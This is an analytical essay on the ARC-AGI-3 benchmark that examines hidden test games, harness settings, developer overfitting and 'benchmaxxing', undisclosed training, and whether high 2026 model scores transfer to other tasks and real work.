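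Hidden games prevent task-specific overfitting, since a recording of one game is useless in another. But domain-specific overfitting can still raise the score on hidden games. ARC Prize therefore also restricts entry to the official leaderboard, which is meant for general-purpose models not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. At launch, every model received the same short prompt saying that it was playing a game and should try to win.

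People who walk into ARC Prize's testing centre knowing nothing about the games can solve them, so ARC Prize reasons that a system with general intelligence should be able to as well. If a developer has explained the likely mechanics to the system beforehand, the system's score partly measures the developer's intelligence. ARC Prize's early tests supported this concern, because a harness that raised one model's score from zero to nearly full marks on one game left it at zero on another.

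Specially prepared systems are still useful despite the exclusion. ARC Prize invites them to its yearly competitions, and its *Leaderboard* describes competition entries as efficient methods built specifically for the prize. Chen's 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 belongs in this category. The score is evidence of whether people can build a cheap, open system for a known type of puzzle, while the official leaderboard is meant to show how models handle a type they weren't built for. Developers can also post their own results on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not normally check.

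General and special preparation can be hard to separate, though. A company might train a model on thousands of varied games to improve its planning, without ARC in mind, and some of those games could closely resemble ARC's. Useful techniques also tend to move from harnesses into models. ARC Prize gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. It expects the best ideas from ARC-AGI-3 harnesses to be built into models too, and the official leaderboard will then include systems that benefit from them.

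### The price of secrecy

Publishing only 25 easy games leaves researchers with little to work on. With ARC-AGI-2, a student could test an idea on 120 public tasks and expect a broadly similar private score. With ARC-AGI-3, an agent might score 90% on the public games and 30% on the hidden ones, and its developer would not know whether it had overfitted or the hidden games were harder. Outsiders also can't detect overfitting by comparing public and private scores, because the two sets are supposed to differ. The shortage may favour large companies, which can more easily afford to build thousands of practice games.

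There are also few hidden games. If a model's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points, its average over 55 games has a margin of error of about 11 points. More games would reduce this error, but they are expensive to make and test. ARC Prize set up a small game studio and had 486 people try 414 candidate games to select the final 135.

Nobody outside ARC Prize can repeat an official test on the hidden games, so outsiders have to trust that the games are as varied, fair and unfamiliar as ARC Prize describes. They can run the winning competition programs on public tasks, because the rules require teams to publish their code, but they can't inspect a commercial model this way. Testing is also expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a run on the semi-private games cost $26,000. The model scored 62.7% on those games, less than six months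 after all the leading models had scored below 1%.

ARC Prize in turn has to trust the companies. Each test of a commercial model sends the semi-private games through the company's interface, and ARC Prize accepts that this carries a small risk of a leak. Running the same model on the fully private games and looking for a drop in score could reveal a leak, but it would expose those games too. ARC Prize gives the models no tools, but it can't see whether they use tools on the company's side.

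The rule against special preparation depends even more on trust, because ARC Prize doesn't see the training data and uses the same interface to test a model whether or not it has practised on a million generated lookalikes. *ARC-AGI-3* promises only to discount gains from direct targeting "to the extent possible". In 2024, the public knew that o3-preview had trained on 300 ARC tasks only because OpenAI had said so. If a company didn't disclose such training, its score would appear on the leaderboard without a note about it, and might look more impressive as a result.

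### A new test each time

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two. ARC Prize has now retired ARC-AGI-2 from its competitions. Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after ARC-AGI-3.

The makers see frequent replacement as part of the method. They look for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, wait for developers to close the gap, and then look for new tasks. Chollet has said that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can find such tasks any longer. A fresh test also gives developers less time to practise, which may be a benchmark's most reliable protection.

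But replacing the test means that a model's 60% on ARC-AGI-3 can't be compared with another's 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so the series does not provide a single scale for tracking progress from 2019 to 2027. Replacement also makes each score valid for a shorter time. A score from the first month of a new version may reveal a good deal about adaptation, while the same score a year later may partly reflect practice.

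ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to test what its makers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. If no program can check whether an idea is any good, such tasks could be harder to practise for, but they would also be harder to mark. Until now, ARC's makers have been able to score every answer exactly, and developers have used the same exactness to generate and check their practice tasks.

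## Checking whether a high score carries over

Between March and November 2026, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100%. To find out what such a rise means, an evaluator can test the same model on the same games with different software around it, then on games that nobody prepared the system for, and finally on work unrelated to ARC. High performance across all three tests is much better evidence of a general ability than a high score that depends on a particular setup.

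### Eight months of scores

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, a model carries only its visible replies and notes from one move to the next. The provider adapter, which ARC Prize introduced later, also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
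| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models when the benchmark launched, and that the others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 had translated some games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

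ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, while Faisal reports 81.2%, the highest score on the standard harness. Both figures are probably right, because the 97.72% most likely comes from a provider adapter. *Results* also lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, which Faisal reports as provider-adapter scores, so it seems to show each model's better score.

The choice of harness also changes which model leads. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable by about 2 points with the adapters and trails by 11 with the standard harness. With only 55 games, some of Fable's 11-point lead may be luck. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models.

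### What the standard harness leaves out

Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, based on the records of play, that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.

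The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A game screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell and no other text, at most 42 screens fit within that limit. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of the public game vc33, so the harness could drop a model's first moves on that level before the model finished it.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

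ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so this tripling exaggerates the change in play. If Sol had completed every level at the same relative efficiency, 13.3% would mean 2.7 times as many actions as the human baseline and 38.3% would mean 1.6 times as many. On the same assumption, Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness would mean only 26% more actions than the baseline. The real runs were surely less uniform, with some levels left unfinished. The baseline is also demanding, since OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

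The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. With the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was 59% of its public score. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well short of Opus 5. This is only a rough guess, but it is a fairer comparison than the one in the headline.

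### Handicap or help?

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
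| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More thinking made the runs cheaper, because Astra then needed fewer moves to finish a game.

On one view, the standard harness handicaps the model. OpenAI trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning over a long task, so a test that deletes the reasoning doesn't measure the product customers use. The people who set the human baseline were allowed to remember their earlier thinking. Chollet largely accepted this argument in July. He told The Decoder's readers, in effect, that companies may not use a harness made for the benchmark, but that general settings open to every customer are "fair game". He conceded that companies are harder to compare when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

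TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposing view, arguing that the adapter fits the system to the test and that the 99.9% should be credited to the assembled system, not the model. Its best evidence is a run with the adapter in which Astra's reasoning effort was set to "none". That run still scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than the model scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

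That result complicates both views. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so losing it can't fully explain the low standard scores. The fuller history of moves may matter more, or the model may have done its thinking in its visible replies. The model could also have become good enough at this kind of game to play without much thought. Heavy practice would produce that skill, but general training might too. Testing the two settings separately, first keeping the reasoning but deleting old moves and then doing the reverse, would narrow down the explanation.

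TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because the model and the harness both made a large difference. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so a change of harness can't explain the difference. With the same two settings turned on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones.

The higher score also warrants caution because OpenAI examined the harness in response to a disappointingly low result. Companies have much less reason to check whether a setting is inflating their scores, so corrections like this will tend to raise scores even when each one is justified. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. ARC Prize limited the opportunity for this by running both harnesses itself and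 publishing both the lower and higher scores.

A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's interface, with the recommended settings, should care more about the adapter score. The standard harness isn't necessarily neutral for comparing companies, even though it looks better for that purpose because the models share it. Switching to the adapter added about 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and probably 16 for Claude Fable 5.2. The standard score partly measures how well a model can work without its earlier reasoning, perhaps by writing good notes. That is a real skill, but not the one most leaderboard readers have in mind.

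### What the companies disclose about training

The argument over harnesses doesn't settle whether Astra had practiced on similar games. Its weights were the same in both harnesses, so if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of such games, both scores would include the benefit.

ARC Prize counts training on generated lookalikes as overfitting. OpenAI writes in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This statement is about the harness and leaves open whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, deliberately or as part of a broader collection of games and puzzles. The announcement credits advances in several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Games with a clear winning condition are well suited to reinforcement learning.

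ARC Prize reported that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This makes it unlikely that Astra was replaying stored solutions, and the hidden games had no public solutions. But training on many varied games would also reward the habit of building a small model of the rules. If Astra learned it that way, the habit might be useful well beyond games or might work only on small grids with a handful of keys.

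OpenAI could settle much of this by stating how many ARC-like games, if any, it used in training. Otherwise, outsiders have to test how far the skill extends.

### Harnesses on unseen games

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize tested whether preparation carries over from one game to another. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. The model stayed the same, so any change in score came from the harness.

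One harness, from Duke University, let the model write short programs to search its record of past screens and moves. The harness had solved all three of the builders' games in about as many actions as people need. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the screens and use the controls, since it played TR87 almost perfectly with the harness. It also concluded that success with such harnesses on familiar games "does not translate to unseen environments". The two published examples don't support that second conclusion very well. TR87 is not one of the three games that ARC Prize names as the builders' targets, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and failed on another, BP35. BP35 may also have been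 too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness. An average over all the unseen games, with and without the harness, would be much more informative than these two extremes.

Later results suggest that good harnesses carry over fairly well within ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56% on private games its members had never seen. Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents tried moves in short batches and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remained available after older material dropped out of the model's context. Faisal reports that the Duke approach, which has a searchable history, won the competition's prize for papers.

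Better memory is useful in almost any long task, so it isn't surprising that it helps on new games. Advice such as "look for a key that removes bars" would help on far fewer games. Even if a harness works on every ARC game, that doesn't show it works on other tasks, especially since the builders of these systems had months to study the format.

A harness can also look better than it is if its developers report scores only on public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, up from 13.3% with the standard one. The team reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which can raise the score by chance.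 The method is sensible and may well generalise, but only a run on hidden games could show that.

### From static puzzles to games

Comparing a model's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a high score carries over. Both tests were designed to measure the same broad ability to adapt, but practice on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 gives a model little direct help in exploring the games in ARC-AGI-3. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize listed in October and November 2026.

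| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but did poorly on the games, so its high puzzle score was not a reliable sign of general adaptability. Practice on grid puzzles may explain the gap, but there are other possible explanations. Unlike static puzzles, the games require exploration and a long memory, and squaring the efficiency ratio pushes the score for clumsy play close to zero. The weaker models may also have run only with the standard harness.

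Earlier training can even hurt a model's performance on a new task. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one of three common failures was that a model mistook a new game for one it knew. A player that mistakes a game for Tetris, for example, will waste moves trying to complete rows. In another failure, the model beat a level without learning how the game worked, so despite its good score it was no better prepared for the next level.

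### From games to useful work

ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence despite its 99.9% score. TNW quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop saying "we lack evidence" for that. ARC Prize describes the main achievement of the earlier tests as "signaling and quantifying the arrival" of the reasoning abilities that made coding agents useful between late 2024 and late 2025.

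Reasoning models made the first big jump on ARC-AGI-1, and companies then built successful programming tools around them. Readers who took o3's score in December 2024 as a sign of an important change were right.

But the claim doesn't show that doing well on ARC and writing good software depend on the same ability. Reasoning training may have improved each separately. Companies spent heavily on training environments for programming, so coding agents may have improved largely because they practised coding. ARC Prize believes that practice also inflated scores on the first two ARC tests during the same period. ARC scores and coding ability could therefore have risen together even if they are only loosely connected.

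A stricter check is whether a model that gains a lot on ARC also gains a lot on other tests. OpenAI's launch announcement includes scores for Sol and its successor, Astra, on many tests. Some of these appear below with the standard-harness results for ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
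| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 |
| FrontierCode Main (programming) | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

Astra improved on all of these tests, but very unevenly. Points aren't comparable across tests, so the size of the gains doesn't show which tests need the most adaptability. Still, if the jump on ARC-AGI-3 reflected one broad ability that helps with everything, we would expect larger gains on the two tests where scores barely moved.

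The larger gains can't be attributed to transfer either. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. That training could have raised the scores on professional tasks independently of whatever raised the ARC score. The figures are also a little unsettled. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five of the published metrics after launch, some by several points, and later reversed one of the changes.

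The testing firm Artificial Analysis also found mixed results. According to TNW, Astra matched Sol's score of 61 on the firm's general index, doing clearly better on long pieces of knowledge work and worse by about the same amount on a set of economically weighted tasks. Comparisons between companies are mixed too. Opus 5 scored about four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but according to OpenAI's figures, the two were almost level on DeepSWE and Opus 5 was ten points behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

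Ordinary work is a harder check, because nobody designs it to be easy to mark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of benchmarks and had just scored 98% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

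So matching people's efficiency at unfamiliar games does not make a model an adequate employee, at least at Epoch. The ARC gains may still have been useful, because a model can improve a great deal and still miss a fixed standard, and an employee knows things about the organisation that a model has to be told. To see whether progress carries over, we would want the older models' results on the same tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt freelance projects and people compare the results with a professional's. It suits this purpose better than a single pass mark because its score is a percentage that can rise gradually as models improve.

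### Why agreement between tests is weak evidence

People often defend a benchmark by citing its correlation with other benchmarks, but a correlation compares models with one another and can be high even when the scores themselves don't carry over. Nine of the models that ARC Prize listed in October and November have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and the two tests rank 32 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order. Yet Inkling 2 Small's scores on the two tests suggest completely different levels of capability.

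It can also survive practice, and even increase because of it. Suppose each model's score on a test is

score = A + P + E

where A is ability, P is the benefit of practice and E is everything peculiar to that one test. Suppose also that a developer who practises for one benchmark practises equally for all of them, so P is the same on every test. Let A have a standard deviation of 10 points across models and E one of 5. P is independent of ability, and its standard deviation rises from 0 to 15 as some developers start to practise heavily. The last row of the table concerns a measure of real work with the same ability and the same amount of noise, but no benefit from practice.

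| Correlation | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Between two benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Between a benchmark and ability | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Between a benchmark and real work | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The benchmarks now agree more closely, mainly because scores on all of them reflect which developers trained their models on similar tasks. Someone who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that the tests had become more trustworthy.

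When practice differs from test to test, it instead makes benchmarks disagree. This probably explains why the study of 61 models and 24 benchmarks found that rankings agreed much better after equal fine-tuning. Low agreement can therefore be a warning sign, but high agreement doesn't show that high scores carry over, because large differences in model size can also make tests agree. The useful correlation is with performance on tasks that developers couldn't or didn't practise for, calculated among models of similar size and age.

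### Isolating transfer

Even that correlation wouldn't show that practice on ARC-like games caused an improvement elsewhere, because Astra differs from Sol in its data, its training methods and probably much else. To isolate transfer, a developer would have to make two copies of one model and train the first on, say, 100,000 generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The second would get the same amount of further training on the material that the games displaced. Both would then take the same tests with the same harness. The results might look like these invented ones.

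| Test | Without the games | With the games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ARC-like games | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Unfamiliar tasks of another kind | 30% | 37% | 7 points |
| Freelance projects | 20% | 21% | 1 point |

Here a fifth of the gain carries over to other unfamiliar tasks, and hardly any to the freelance projects. The experiment needs the second copy because any further training might have raised all three scores a little.

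Small amounts of transfer are hard to measure. With 100 freelance projects, the 1-point difference would have a standard error of nearly 6 points if the copies worked on separate projects, so the true effect could easily be zero or 10 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take more than 3,000 projects for each copy. Giving both copies the same projects would reduce that number, but people would still have to judge thousands of pieces of work.

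Only the developer of a closed model can run this experiment on it, and developers have little incentive to publish a result suggesting that a record score doesn't carry over to other tasks. Outsiders can run it on open models. Frieder's system would be a convenient place to start, because it uses an open model and one of the entries selected for ARC-AGI-3 switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning partway through the run. Testing the weights from before and after that training on programming or office tasks, with the rest of the system unchanged, would give a first estimate of how much of the gain carries over to tasks outside the game.
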